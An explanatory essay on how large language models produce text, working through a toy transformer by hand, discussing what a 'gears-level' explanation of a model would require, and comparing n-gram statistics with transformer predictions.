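# How large language models produce text: what a gears-level explanation would need, and whether one exists

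## What is known about how a language model works, and what is not?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next piece is, and then one of them is added to the text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. People designed the arithmetic and know every step of it, but an automatic procedure sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the arithmetic uses, during training on a large body of text. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how the model answers a letter or explains a joke. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain how models do such things.

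"I don't understand how GPT-4 can talk," wrote Lucius Bushnaq, a physicist by training who works on interpretability, in a thread of short posts he started on the forum LessWrong in July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the year before. He compared himself to a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. A blueprint of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much, because he has no idea that a combustion engine is possible, and so no idea how any arrangement of metal could drive itself down a road. Bushnaq wanted the equivalent of knowing about the engine, which for him meant a sketch of Python code that he could write himself, "without a numeric optimizer as an intermediary", and that would be able to talk.

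LessWrong's writers call what he was missing a gears-level model, meaning an explanation whose parts constrain one another so tightly that someone could work out a missing part from the rest. If an engine is missing a piston, for example, a mechanic can tell from the other parts what belongs there. Some of the people who replied asked how anyone would judge such an explanation, and others doubted that a useful one exists. Both disputes are easier to follow with some knowledge of the part of a language model that is fully understood.

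### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "nicholas" might split into "nich", "o" and "las" (Nicholas Carlini, *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, 2023). The model is a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens so far and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the list and runs the function again on the longer list. A chatbot writes its entire reply by repeating these steps. Andrej Karpathy explains in *microgpt* (2026) that a chat is just an odd-looking document and that the chatbot's reply is its continuation.

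The function at the centre of this loop is a transformer. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads that list and adds to its values. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately.

A toy version is small enough to compute by hand. Its vocabulary has four tokens, *the*, *cat*, *sat* and the full stop, and the text so far is *the cat*. Its residual stream is two numbers wide, and it has one attention head and one MLP layer. Unlike real models, the toy doesn't mark each token's position, rescale the stream before each step, or pass the attention head's output through another table of weights. The figures are rounded.

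The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. In this example, the entry for *the* is (1, 0) and the entry for *cat* is (0, 1). The next token depends on the stream at the last position, so we follow the stream for *cat*, which starts at (0, 1).

Next, the attention head computes three lists of numbers from the stream at each position, using three tables of weights. They go by the names query, key and value. The head compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_t$ of every token up to and including the current one, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

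$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t a_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query (2 in the toy), $v_t$ is the value at position $t$, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum is called the softmax. Suppose the toy's query table swaps the two numbers in the stream and doubles them, while keys and values copy the stream. Then *cat* has the query (2, 0), and the keys are (1, 0) for *the* and (0, 1) for *cat*. The dot products are 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1.41 and 0, the exponentials are 4.11 and 1, and the attention weights are 0.80 for *the* and 0.20 for *cat*. The head's output is 0.80 × (1, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (0.80, 0.20). Adding this to the stream gives (0.80, 1.20).

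The MLP layer in the toy model has two units. One adds the two numbers in the stream and gets 2.00. The other subtracts the second number from the first and gets −0.39. The layer replaces negative results with zero, so this unit adds nothing to the stream. The first unit adds a quarter of its value, 0.50, to the first number in the stream. The stream now holds (1.30, 1.20).

Last come the output scores. Each vocabulary token has its own row of weights: (−1, −1) for *the*, (1, −1) for *cat*, (1, 1) for *sat* and (−1, 1) for the full stop. Multiplying each row into the stream gives −2.50, 0.11, 2.50 and −0.11, and a second softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A real model computes them only at the end, but nothing prevents applying the output rows earlier to see what each step contributed:

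| After | Stream at *cat* | *the* | *cat* | *sat* | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 6.0% | 6.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention | (0.80, 1.20) | 1.4% | 7.0% | 76.3% | 15.3% |
| MLP layer | (1.30, 1.20) | 0.6% | 7.8% | 85.3% | 6.3% |

Based on *cat* alone, *sat* and the full stop are equally likely to come next. The attention head adds a small amount of information from *the*, which makes *sat* more likely, and the MLP layer increases the difference. The program then samples a token, most likely *sat*, and repeats the process with *the cat sat*.

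The temperature, a setting that divides the scores before the softmax, controls how random the draw is. Karpathy uses 0.5 for his samples, which in the toy example would raise the probability of *sat* from 85% to almost 99%. Carlini's program always takes the top score instead of drawing at random.

### Loss, and where the weights come from

Researchers measure how good such a predictor is by its cross-entropy loss, which is its average surprise over the tokens in a text. The surprise at each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

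If the next token is *sat*, the toy model's loss at this position is −ln 0.853 = 0.16. If it is a full stop, the loss is −ln 0.063 = 2.77. The average over two passages, one of each sort, is 1.46. Giving each of the four tokens 25% would result in a slightly lower loss of 1.39 (ln 4), so confident predictions reduce the average loss only if they are right often enough.

Training searches for weights that make the loss small. For each weight, a procedure called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. An optimizer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats on the next batch of text, without anyone deciding what a particular weight is for. This is the "numeric optimizer" that Bushnaq wanted to do without.

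After this first stage, the model continues documents but does not yet behave like an assistant. To turn it into a chatbot, as Karpathy describes, developers train it further on curated conversations, and then on its own replies, scored by people or software. These two later stages change the model's weights but not the arithmetic it performs.

### How little code it takes

All of this takes little code. Karpathy's file has about 200 lines of Python, uses no outside libraries, and both trains the model and generates text. The transformer and its helper functions take up about fifty of those lines. His earlier nanoGPT, which trains medium-sized models at a practical speed, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023). Carlini's C program runs GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in roughly 3,000 bytes, of which the transformer takes 600. He says it is missing essentially nothing "except for the actual model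 weights".

The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights, according to Karpathy's compact implementation, *minGPT*. Carlini's program reads each weight from disk as a 32-bit number, or four bytes, so the weights take up nearly 500 million bytes, about 165,000 times the size of the code that uses them.

Karpathy's small model shows what the weights contribute, because the transformer code is the same before and after training and only the weights change. The model has 4,192 weights and trains on about 32,000 first names, which it reads letter by letter. Its 27 tokens are the 26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name. The weights start as small random numbers, and the loss is then about 3.3 (ln 27), the same as guessing evenly among the 27 tokens. Sampling from the model at this point produces strings of random letters. After 1,000 training steps, the loss is around 2.37, about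 the same as guessing evenly among eleven tokens, and the output includes "kamon", "karai" and "vialan", along with some existing names, such as "anna".

The toy model is a cruder example of the same point. With the output rows for *the* and *sat* swapped, the same arithmetic gives *the* an 85% probability of following *the cat*.

Karpathy writes that the mechanism is "fully contained in the 200 lines", and he is right in the sense that the code leaves out no further step. Commercial models, by his account, train on trillions of tokens, have vocabularies of around 100,000, more than 100 layers and hundreds of billions of weights, and handle token positions differently. But they keep the core arrangement of attention and MLP layers along a residual stream, so someone who has followed the small program knows, in outline, what a far larger model computes.

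The 200 lines of code don't answer Bushnaq, because they would be the same for a model that talks and a model that babbles. Karpathy explains that training works because the weights settle into values that capture regularities in the data, such as "q" and "u" tending to appear together and three consonants rarely appearing in a row. For first names, this comes close to a real explanation, because a person could write down a few dozen such regularities and get a passable name generator. Nobody has such a list for GPT-4, and it isn't clear that a list is the right thing to look for. Karpathy adds that the model doesn't learn explicit rules, only a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. The code is no evidence for that either way, because fifty lines of matrix multiplication can implement explicit rules as readily as a mass of statistical associations, given the right weights.

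In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compares the work to recovering at least part of a program's source code from its compiled form, the machine instructions that a processor executes. In this comparison, the transformer's code corresponds to the processor's manual and the weights to the compiled program. You can know the manual by heart and still have no idea whether the program plays chess or does payroll. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because a compiled program normally has source code that a person wrote and could follow, while no source code ever existed for the trained weights.

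### Features, circuits and ablation

The toy is simple enough to explain completely with three terms from interpretability. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. In the toy, the first number in the stream at *cat* is zero until the attention head adds 0.80 to it, and that 0.80 is a record that *the* came earlier. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do one identifiable job. In the toy, the head that fetches the record and the output row that uses it to raise the score for *sat* form a circuit.

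Ablation means switching off or replacing a part of the model to see what changes in its output. Setting the head's output to zero and running the rest as before lowers the probability of *sat* from 85% to 55% and raises that of the full stop from 6% to 33%. This shows that the head matters, but not what it does. *Sat* remains the most likely next token without the head because the MLP layer also raises its probability.

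The MLP layer adds to the first number in the stream, which is also used to record that *the* has appeared. It would do this even for a text that began with *cat* and contained no *the*, so that number is not a reliable sign that *the* has appeared. This problem arises even in a model with a stream two numbers wide and weights picked by hand. The smallest GPT-2 has a stream of 768 numbers and twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and it comes with no description of what any of them does.

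## What would count as a gears-level understanding of text generation?

Whether an explanation is gears-level depends on how its parts fit together. Someone could read a description of every attention head in GPT-2 and still be in the position of Bushnaq's scholar, who has the blueprint of a car but has never heard of engines. The term "gears-level" comes from *Gears in understanding*, a LessWrong post by Valentine, whose main example is a box.

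### Gears in a box

One gear sticks out of the box on the left and another on the right, and the box hides whatever connects them. Someone turns the left gear counterclockwise. With the lid on, the right gear could turn either way. With the lid off, an observer sees a row of meshed gears, each turning the opposite way from its neighbour, and only one answer is possible. Valentine has three tests for the difference:

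- If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer from that?
- How incoherent is it to imagine that the model is right but one part of it is different?
- If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the others?

A model of the closed box does badly on all three. If you wrongly guess that the right gear turns clockwise, you learn at most whether the number of gears is odd or even. Both directions are easy to imagine, and if you forget the right one, you have to look again. With the box open, a wrong prediction means you missed something specific, such as a gear that slides along a track instead of rotating. You can't reverse one gear without changing the others, and you can work out a forgotten direction by counting from the left.

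Valentine also applies the tests to schoolchildren adding 25 and 18. A pupil who carries the 1 because the teacher said so gets the right answer, but can easily imagine a world where you don't carry, and would be stuck after forgetting the rule. A pupil who sees that 5 + 8 makes one ten and three ones would be able to work the rule out again. Both get the same answer, so you can't tell from the answer alone which pupil understands addition.

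The toy transformer from the last section partly passes the tests. Its attention head writes a record of *the* into the first number of the stream, and this record raises the score for *sat*. Someone who knew that, but had lost the first weight in the output row for *sat*, could work out that the weight is positive, but not that it is exactly 1. This partial success fits Valentine's view that gears are a matter of degree, ranging from a heap of unconnected facts to a system of axioms. He distinguishes having gears from being accurate, since a model's parts can fit together tightly and still describe the wrong machine. The tests also don't fully define the term, a caution that LessWrong's reference page, *gears level*, repeats.

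John Wentworth came closer to a definition in *Gears vs Behavior* (2019). He imagines hundreds of teams competing to predict how a wheel on a box turns when someone turns a crank, using hundreds of thousands of measurements. The winning statistical model is extremely accurate but doesn't describe the gears inside the box. A box with three gears can behave identically to a box with five, and the model's predictions would be the same for both. On Wentworth's definition, a gears-level model makes predictions about the inside of the box, which could be false even if every prediction about the wheel is right.

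The difference shows when conditions change. If a motor turns the crank faster than any hand could, the statistical model has no data for that speed, but a person who has seen the gears can work out what will happen. Wentworth's real-world example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in almost a century of economic data in which unemployment was low when inflation was high. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who modelled what individual people expect, predicted that the pattern would break down once people expected inflation. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years.

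In 2021 someone on LessWrong asked, *Is “gears-level” just a synonym for “mechanistic”?*, and proposed switching to "mechanistic" because outsiders know the word. One participant preferred "causal". Another objected that checking a proof gives a person a gears-level grasp of it that trusting an expert does not, although mathematical facts have no causes. Defenders of "gears-level" liked its suggestion that a model should be specific enough to build. Someone also complained that each gear is itself a black box, since nobody asks what it is made of.

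The charge of renaming seems mostly fair for language models. All their parts are causal, and it matters little which word people use. Philosophers and neuroscientists who write about mechanisms have also drawn distinctions that the gear metaphor blurs.

### Levels and mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in *Vision* (1982) three levels for explaining a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. An adding machine, for example, computes the sum of two numbers because a shopper who buys two items owes the sum of their prices. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents the numbers and which steps it takes, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level covers what physically performs the steps, such as brass wheels or transistors.

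Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. They write that researchers know essentially everything at the implementation level, which consists of the matrix multiplications and the chips that carry them out. Understanding is incomplete at the higher levels, which concern what the numbers represent and which steps lead from one to the next. Bushnaq's Python sketch would belong to the algorithmic level.

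*Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), an influential paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver that draws mainly on biology, defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a finishing condition. A description of a mechanism stops at the parts its field treats as basic. This answers the complaint that gears are themselves black boxes, because a mechanic can explain a gearbox without the physics of steel. In a language model, the starting condition is the list of tokens so far, the finishing condition is a probability for every possible next token, and addition and multiplication are a natural place for the description to stop.

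Craver later distinguished models of how something could work from models of how it actually works (*When Mechanistic Models Explain*, 2006). The pupil's decimal method is a how-possibly model of addition in a computer, because it gives the right sums but the computer works in binary. Craver also warned that filler words such as "encode" and "process" can make a gap in an explanation look like a step. An account of GPT-4 in which the middle layers "process the meaning" has this kind of gap, because it leaves out how they do it.

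Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn similar ideas into four criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability, which looks for causal mechanisms inside networks. An explanation must be model-level, accounting for the network's probabilities but not for the software that draws tokens or calls tools. It must be ontic, referring to things that really exist in the network. It must be causal-mechanistic, going step by step from input to output without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, which the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines as yielding testable predictions.

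They also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness requires that, for inputs from a stated body of text $D$, the intermediate values $s_i$ that the explanation gives for each layer $i$ are close to the model's activations $x_i$. Wentworth's boxes with three and five gears match only in the behavioural sense. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given explanation of a real model also has explanatory faithfulness.

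### Four explanations that fall short

The most common explanation of how a language model writes is that it predicts the next token. The explanation is true and belongs to Marr's computational level, but it is also true of Karpathy's name generator before training, when the generator produced random letters. Nothing found inside GPT-4 could refute the explanation, so it has no gears in Wentworth's sense. It resembles what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a telic explanation, which explains a thing by its purpose, such as saying that the heart is for pumping blood.

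The source code comes closer to a gears-level explanation, because its lines constrain one another. If someone deleted the final softmax, a careful reader could tell that something must turn the scores into probabilities. But these gears only explain why the probabilities add up to 1, not why *sat* follows *the cat*, which depends on the weights.

Adding the full list of weights produces an explanation that, read literally, meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria. It describes the network itself, every number in it exists in the network, the causal chain from input to output has no gaps, and anyone can check its predictions. But they don't count it as understanding, and compare it to a physicist knowing everything about every particle in the universe. On their view, understanding also requires compression, meaning a shorter account from which a person could reproduce the data or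 predict more of it. They add that compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. The explanation also fails Valentine's third test, because if one of GPT-2's 124 million weights were erased, nobody could work it out by reading the others. An optimizer could find a usable replacement by trying values on text, but Bushnaq wanted to do without that kind of help.

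A table of word pairs lists, for every word, how often each other word came next in some body of text. A few lines of code can build and use one, and every number in it has a plain meaning. But its rows don't constrain one another, so someone could change what follows *cat* and the row for *dog* would still look plausible. The table also describes the toy transformer incorrectly. It gives *cat* the same successors whatever came earlier, whereas the toy's attention head makes *sat* more likely when *the* came before.

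### Code that a person could write

Bushnaq's standard, handwritten code that can talk, excludes all four. "It predicts the next token" isn't code, the source code can't talk without weights, the weights come from an optimizer rather than a programmer, and a table of word pairs soon produces incoherent sentences. The standard also excludes vague steps such as "process the meaning", which a computer can't execute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise want explanations to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that one could imagine formalising until it runs.

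The ban on optimizers is less clear than it looks. In a table of word pairs, dividing each count by the total for its row gives

$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{n(a,b)}{n(a)},$$

where $n(a,b)$ is how often word $b$ followed word $a$, and $n(a)$ is how often any word followed $a$. These are exactly the probabilities that minimise the cross-entropy loss on the text, so a perfect optimizer would arrive at the same table. What makes the table easy to understand is that anyone can say what each entry stands for, however it got there. The same goes for facts. A program that can chat about Paris needs facts about Paris, and it would be odd to insist that its author type them in from memory. A large data file seems compatible with Bushnaq's request as long as the author can say what is in it and how the program uses it.

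A more serious weakness is that a handwritten program might be able to talk but work nothing like GPT-4. If the scholar learned to build a steam carriage, he would know how a vehicle can drive itself down a road, but he would be wrong about how the Corolla works. The program is therefore only a how-possibly explanation. Bushnaq also asked for the "key internal gears of LLMs", so he wanted an explanation that matches how real LLMs work. Still, even a how-possibly explanation would be a large advance for someone who has no idea how a program could talk.

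The standard may also be too strict. One person who agreed with the spirit of Bushnaq's post thought it might be enough to know the principles by which GPT-4 talks, without being able to write a talking machine from scratch.

### Why Bushnaq would not start with a list of parts

Bushnaq contrasted his request with enumerative safety, the idea of describing every part of a network to check that each one looks safe. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions some of the assumptions behind this plan. It identifies a version of the plan, which involves checking every feature of a model, in two earlier works, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Interpretability Dreams*. According to Bushnaq, people who like the plan often also discuss a trade-off between how complete and precise an explanation is and how much space it takes to write down.

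He considers all of this premature. His scholar could catalogue every part of the Corolla and would still describe a spark plug as a ceramic stub with a wire through it. The scholar couldn't tell whether the stub was dangerous, and debating how long the catalogue should be wouldn't help him.

One person who replied questioned whether the work can be done in that order. They were unsure whether a researcher who starts from the individual parts could explain how GPT-4 talks without first being able to explain arbitrary parts of it very accurately. If not, the general explanation and the detailed account of the parts would have to come together. They agreed that working from the top down, starting with the more basic questions, looked promising.

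Another reply is an objection to the analogy itself. If the scholar knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol ignites and expands, a frame-by-frame account of the moving car would eventually convince him that it can move. His only difficulty would be fitting the account into his head. On this view, we already have the equivalent building blocks for neural networks, the arithmetic operations.

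But everyone already knows that GPT-4 can talk, and most of the problem is making the explanation short enough for a person to understand. Even the smallest GPT-2 performs about 250 million operations for every token, roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. The reply is more helpful on what to compress. It compares an explanation with the complete record of the model's computation on all its training text, which is vastly longer than the list of weights.

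### How much loss, on which text, in how many lines?

Another participant asked Bushnaq how much loss in performance he would accept, over how wide a range of GPT-4's abilities, and in how many lines of Python. This person doubted that anyone today could write a comprehensible sketch of reasonable length in a reasonable time, and asked how hopeful Bushnaq would be of getting one for a clever person's brain.

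The request for numbers is fair. Without them, a program that prints the same paragraph every time would count as talking, and a Python file with 124 million unexplained constants would count as a sketch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about explanations in general. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

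The choice of measure can change the verdict completely. When researchers replace part of a model with their own reconstruction of it, they often report the "loss recovered":

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{destroyed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{destroyed}}$ is the loss after wiping out the model's activations at that point. In an example from Bushnaq's thread, the original loss is 2, the reconstruction raises it to 3, and wiping out the activations raises it to 13. The score is 1 − 1/11, or 91%, which is high even though a far weaker model might also reach a loss of 3.

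Bushnaq would rather ask how much computing power it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. On that scale, a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more computing power when the loss is already low. The conversion is hard to work out, as another researcher replied, because it needs a reliable curve relating computing power to loss for that kind of model.

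An average can also hide which abilities a model has lost. One comment in the thread guesses that 5% of GPT-4's circuits might be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right. Another recommends talking to the degraded model to find out how it is worse.

People need a threshold to settle a disagreement about whether a particular sketch is an engine, or to compare two sketches, though Bushnaq has a point that nobody needs one to recognise the first engine they see. The requirements below don't fix the thresholds, but anyone who proposes an explanation must state them. Let $M$ be the trained model, $P$ the program that someone offers as an explanation of it, and $D$ a body of text not used to make either.

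1. The author of $P$ names the model $M$ and the kind of text $D$ that it covers.
2. $P$ runs from the tokens so far to probabilities for the next token without borrowing weights from $M$. If a step is missing, the author marks it as a blank.
3. On $D$, the loss of $P$ exceeds the loss of $M$ by no more than a stated amount. The author also estimates the computing power needed to train an equally good model, and shows samples of the text that $P$ writes.
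4. The author reports the length of $P$, with lines of code and table entries counted separately, and the total is far smaller than the number of weights in $M$.
5. A person can say what every table and constant in $P$ stands for, and can work out roughly what a missing part must do from the parts that remain.
6. The intermediate values in $P$ match those in $M$, and changing a part of $P$ has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of $M$. Otherwise $P$ shows how a machine could write such text, and leaves open how $M$ does it.

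## What must a program do to write fluent text, and how far do word counts and handwritten rules get?

Anyone who wants to write a program that talks first has to know what the job involves. The following paragraph is ordinary, but writing it takes most of the skills that fluent English needs:

> Nora Velk and her brother Tim took the night train to Paris, where an aunt had lent them her flat. The keys that Tim had promised to bring were in his other coat, at home. "You had one job," said Nora. In the morning they stood within sight of the Eiffel Tower and rang a locksmith, who asked for a name. "Velk," said Nora.

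A program that writes this text one word at a time makes 64 choices, not counting punctuation. The table lists seven of them, with the distance back to the earliest word that helps determine each one.

| Next word | Task | What settles it | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *job* | common sequences | *You had one* | 3 words |
| *were* | agreement and nesting | *keys* is plural | 7 words |
| *Nora* (after *job*) | who is who | *Tim* forgot the keys | 17 words |
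| *rang* | style | the narrator says *flat* | 34 words |
| *locksmith* | topic and plot | nobody has the *keys* | 34 words |
| *Eiffel* | facts | they are in *Paris* | 39 words |
| *Velk* (second time) | reuse of earlier material | *Velk* in the first sentence | 60 words |

The verb *were* is hard because the clause *that Tim had promised to bring* separates it from its subject, *the keys*. When the clause ends, the program has to return to the unfinished main sentence and make the verb agree with *keys*, although *Tim* is closer. A program that used only the last word, *bring*, would be more likely to continue with *it* or *them*. Quotation marks are a similar problem, since the program has to close any that it opens.

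After "You had one job", *said Tim* would be as grammatical as *said Nora* but would make no sense, because Tim left the keys at home. An American narrator would probably have written *called* instead of *rang*. The surname *Velk* is so rare that other texts are little help, and the program has to copy it from the first sentence. Trained models do this partly with attention heads known as induction heads.

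The tasks also overlap. Choosing *Eiffel* requires knowing a fact about Paris and following the plot, since the tower would be out of place if the siblings were still on the train. Most choices have more than one good answer, such as *phoned* instead of *rang*, so the program needs sensible probabilities for many words at each step.

### Counting which words follow which

The simplest program for the job extends the table of word pairs from the last section. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous $n-1$ words, by counting what followed them in some body of text. Suppose the text is *the cat sat on the mat. the dog sat on the rug. the cat saw the dog.* A 3-gram model uses the last two words. If someone types *the dog saw*, these are the entries it needs:

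| Last words | Times in the text | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *dog saw* | 0 | nothing |
| *saw* | 1 | *the* |
| *saw the* | 1 | *dog* |
| *the dog* | 2 | *sat* once, a full stop once |

The pair *dog saw* never occurs, so the program drops the older word and looks up *saw* alone, a step called backoff. That lookup gives *the*, and looking up *saw the* gives *dog*. After *the dog*, a full stop has an even chance of coming next, which would complete *the dog saw the dog*. That sentence is new and grammatical, though a person would probably have written *the cat* at the end. If the program draws *sat* instead, it ends up with *the dog saw the dog sat on the mat*, because the table doesn't record that the sentence already has a verb.

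*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses this kind of model because every probability in it is easy to compute and inspect, and does not claim that it is a realistic stand-in for a transformer. A common variant also gives some credit to words that never followed the full context. If $C$ stands for a count, $h$ for the last few words and $h'$ for the same words without the oldest, the score of the next word $w$ is

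$$S(w \mid h) = \begin{cases} C(h,w)/C(h) & \text{if } C(h,w) > 0 \\ 0.4 \times S(w \mid h') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When no words are left in $h$, the score is $w$'s share of all the words in the text. After *on the*, for example, *mat* and *rug* score 1/2 each. *Cat* never followed *on the*, but it followed *the* two times out of six, so it scores 0.4 × 2/6 = 0.13. The scores need not add up to 1. Thorsten Brants and colleagues introduced the method in 2007 and called it "stupid backoff".

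Longer contexts help, up to a point. After *the dog sat on the*, a 3-gram model is equally likely to choose *mat* or *rug*, while a 5-gram model always chooses *rug*, which is where the dog sat. But the 5-gram model is only copying its text. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of *London is the biggest city in*, where a 3-gram model uses only *city in* and ignores *London*. The same work puts the realistic limit at four or five words, because longer sequences rarely repeat in real text. Most reasonable sentences typed into Google have no exact match. In the paragraph about Paris, a 5-gram model has enough context to predict *job*, but the clues in the table's other six rows are outside its range.

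Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, printed samples of text produced from such statistics. Letters drawn with equal probability give strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". If each letter depends on the two before it, the result is pronounceable ("WHEY CRATICT FROURE BIRS"). If each word depends on the one before it, the sample begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Shannon noticed that the samples stay reasonably coherent over about twice the range of the statistics used to produce them. He concluded that a sufficiently complex random process could satisfactorily represent a source such as English. He seems to have been right, since a language model that draws one token at a time is a random process of this kind. But his samples don't show what the complexity would have to consist of.

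*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on how many preceding tokens a prediction can use. For each prediction, the program finds the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in its text, and predicts from what followed it there. Even a table of 5-grams would take up 28 terabytes for a text of 1.4 trillion tokens, so the program instead stores a sorted index of every position in the text and counts matches on request.

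They tested the program on text written by people. It searched a collection of 360 billion tokens, from which they had removed documents that overlapped too much with the test text. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for conventional n-gram models. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the figure rose above 75%.

The program was mostly successful at finishing words that span several tokens, such as *hippopotamus*, and common phrases and names that had already begun, such as *Trinity College* after the letters *Tr*. It was poor at predicting the first token of a name, which is where a writer needs to know the fact. So removing the limit on length helps a lot with common sequences, but does little to help a program supply a fact, as it must to write *Eiffel*.

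### How closely do simple statistics match a transformer?

An explanation of a language model has to account for the model's predictions, which aren't always the words that people wrote. Nguyen (2024) measured how often rules built from n-grams give the same top prediction as a transformer in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*. Each rule takes up to seven preceding tokens and keeps, drops or blanks out each one. For the context *the tired dog*, one rule counts what followed that exact phrase, another drops *tired* and counts what followed *the dog*, and a third counts what followed *the*, any word, and *dog*. There are 378 distinct rules.

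For every token in a set of unseen texts, Nguyen computed each rule's prediction and picked the rule whose prediction was closest to the transformer's. He did this for a model with 160 million weights trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and for one with 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia.

| Share of tokens with the same top choice | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
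| Best of 378 rules and transformer | 79% | 68% |
| One fixed backoff rule and transformer | 57% | 44% |
| Transformer and actual text | 70% | 55% |

In one story, for example, the text reads *Roxy loved to climb*, but the transformer and the best rule both give *play* as their top prediction after *loved to*.

The first row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the method needs the transformer's output to choose a rule, and with 378 attempts per token, some rule will often match. The method therefore can't run on its own, and Nguyen calls the result a description rather than an explanation. The backoff rule in the second row does run on its own, but it disagrees with the transformer on almost half of the tokens in children's stories.

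A rule can also share the transformer's top choice but give other tokens different probabilities. On TinyStories, matching the transformer's probabilities would require moving an average of 27% of the total probability from some tokens to others for the best rule, and 47% for the fixed backoff rule.

Another approach is to use the same formula for every word. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tried to predict the probability that a model gives to the word that comes next from three simple quantities:

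$$\log p_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p_{\text{1-gram}} + \beta_2 \log p_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_3 \times \text{similarity}$$

The 1-gram probability is how common the word is, and the 5-gram probability depends on the four preceding words. The similarity measures how close the word is in meaning to the words in its context. They examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and fitted the four numbers $\beta$ separately for each snapshot.

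The formula explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. This peak came early in training, when the models still wrote poorly and word frequency had its strongest effect on their predictions. In all the models, the predictions then moved away from word frequency and closer to 5-gram statistics, and the fit of the formula dropped. It dropped furthest in the largest models, as they began to do well on standard benchmarks, though it stayed above 50%.

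Even the 50% comes from a fairly easy test. Michaelov and colleagues used words from single sentences, so the test could not include *locksmith* with its clue two sentences earlier. They also left out any sentence with a capital letter after the first word, which excludes nearly all names, including *Eiffel* and *Velk*. The score covers only the probability of the word that actually came next, not how the model divides the remaining probability among the alternatives.

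*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) also found that larger models depart further from n-gram statistics. It compared predictions from the Pythia family of models with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia, and the rank correlation fell from 0.57 for a model with 70 million weights to 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. Nguyen found hardly any change with size between 160 million and 1.4 billion weights. The two results are compatible, since a larger model could match any single n-gram rule less closely while still matching one or another of several hundred.

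Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that language models whose probabilities are closest to n-gram statistics are the best at predicting eye movements during reading. They propose that this is why models can get worse at predicting reading time as they get better at predicting the next word.

Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026), in *The Count*, measured how much word counts help in training. They gave transformers with 60 million to 1 billion weights an extra input, a precomputed table of what usually follows the last few tokens. Standard transformers would need 46% to 89% more computing power to reach the same loss. Bushnaq wanted to measure explanations on this same scale of computing power. The result shows that a standard transformer uses a substantial amount of computing power to learn n-gram statistics. But the table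 for the larger models took up 797 gigabytes and helped less than doubling the computing power would, and the experiment's largest training run used about a thousand times as much computing power as its smallest.

### Why matching most words does not produce coherent text

A program that agrees with a good writer on 79% of words may still be far from writing well, because some words matter far more than others. If the paragraph about Paris had *said Tim* after "You had one job", it would still match the original in 63 words out of 64, but the reader would no longer know who forgot the keys. The correct predictions from count statistics are disproportionately the ends of words and stock phrases, while a story often depends on a few words such as *locksmith*.

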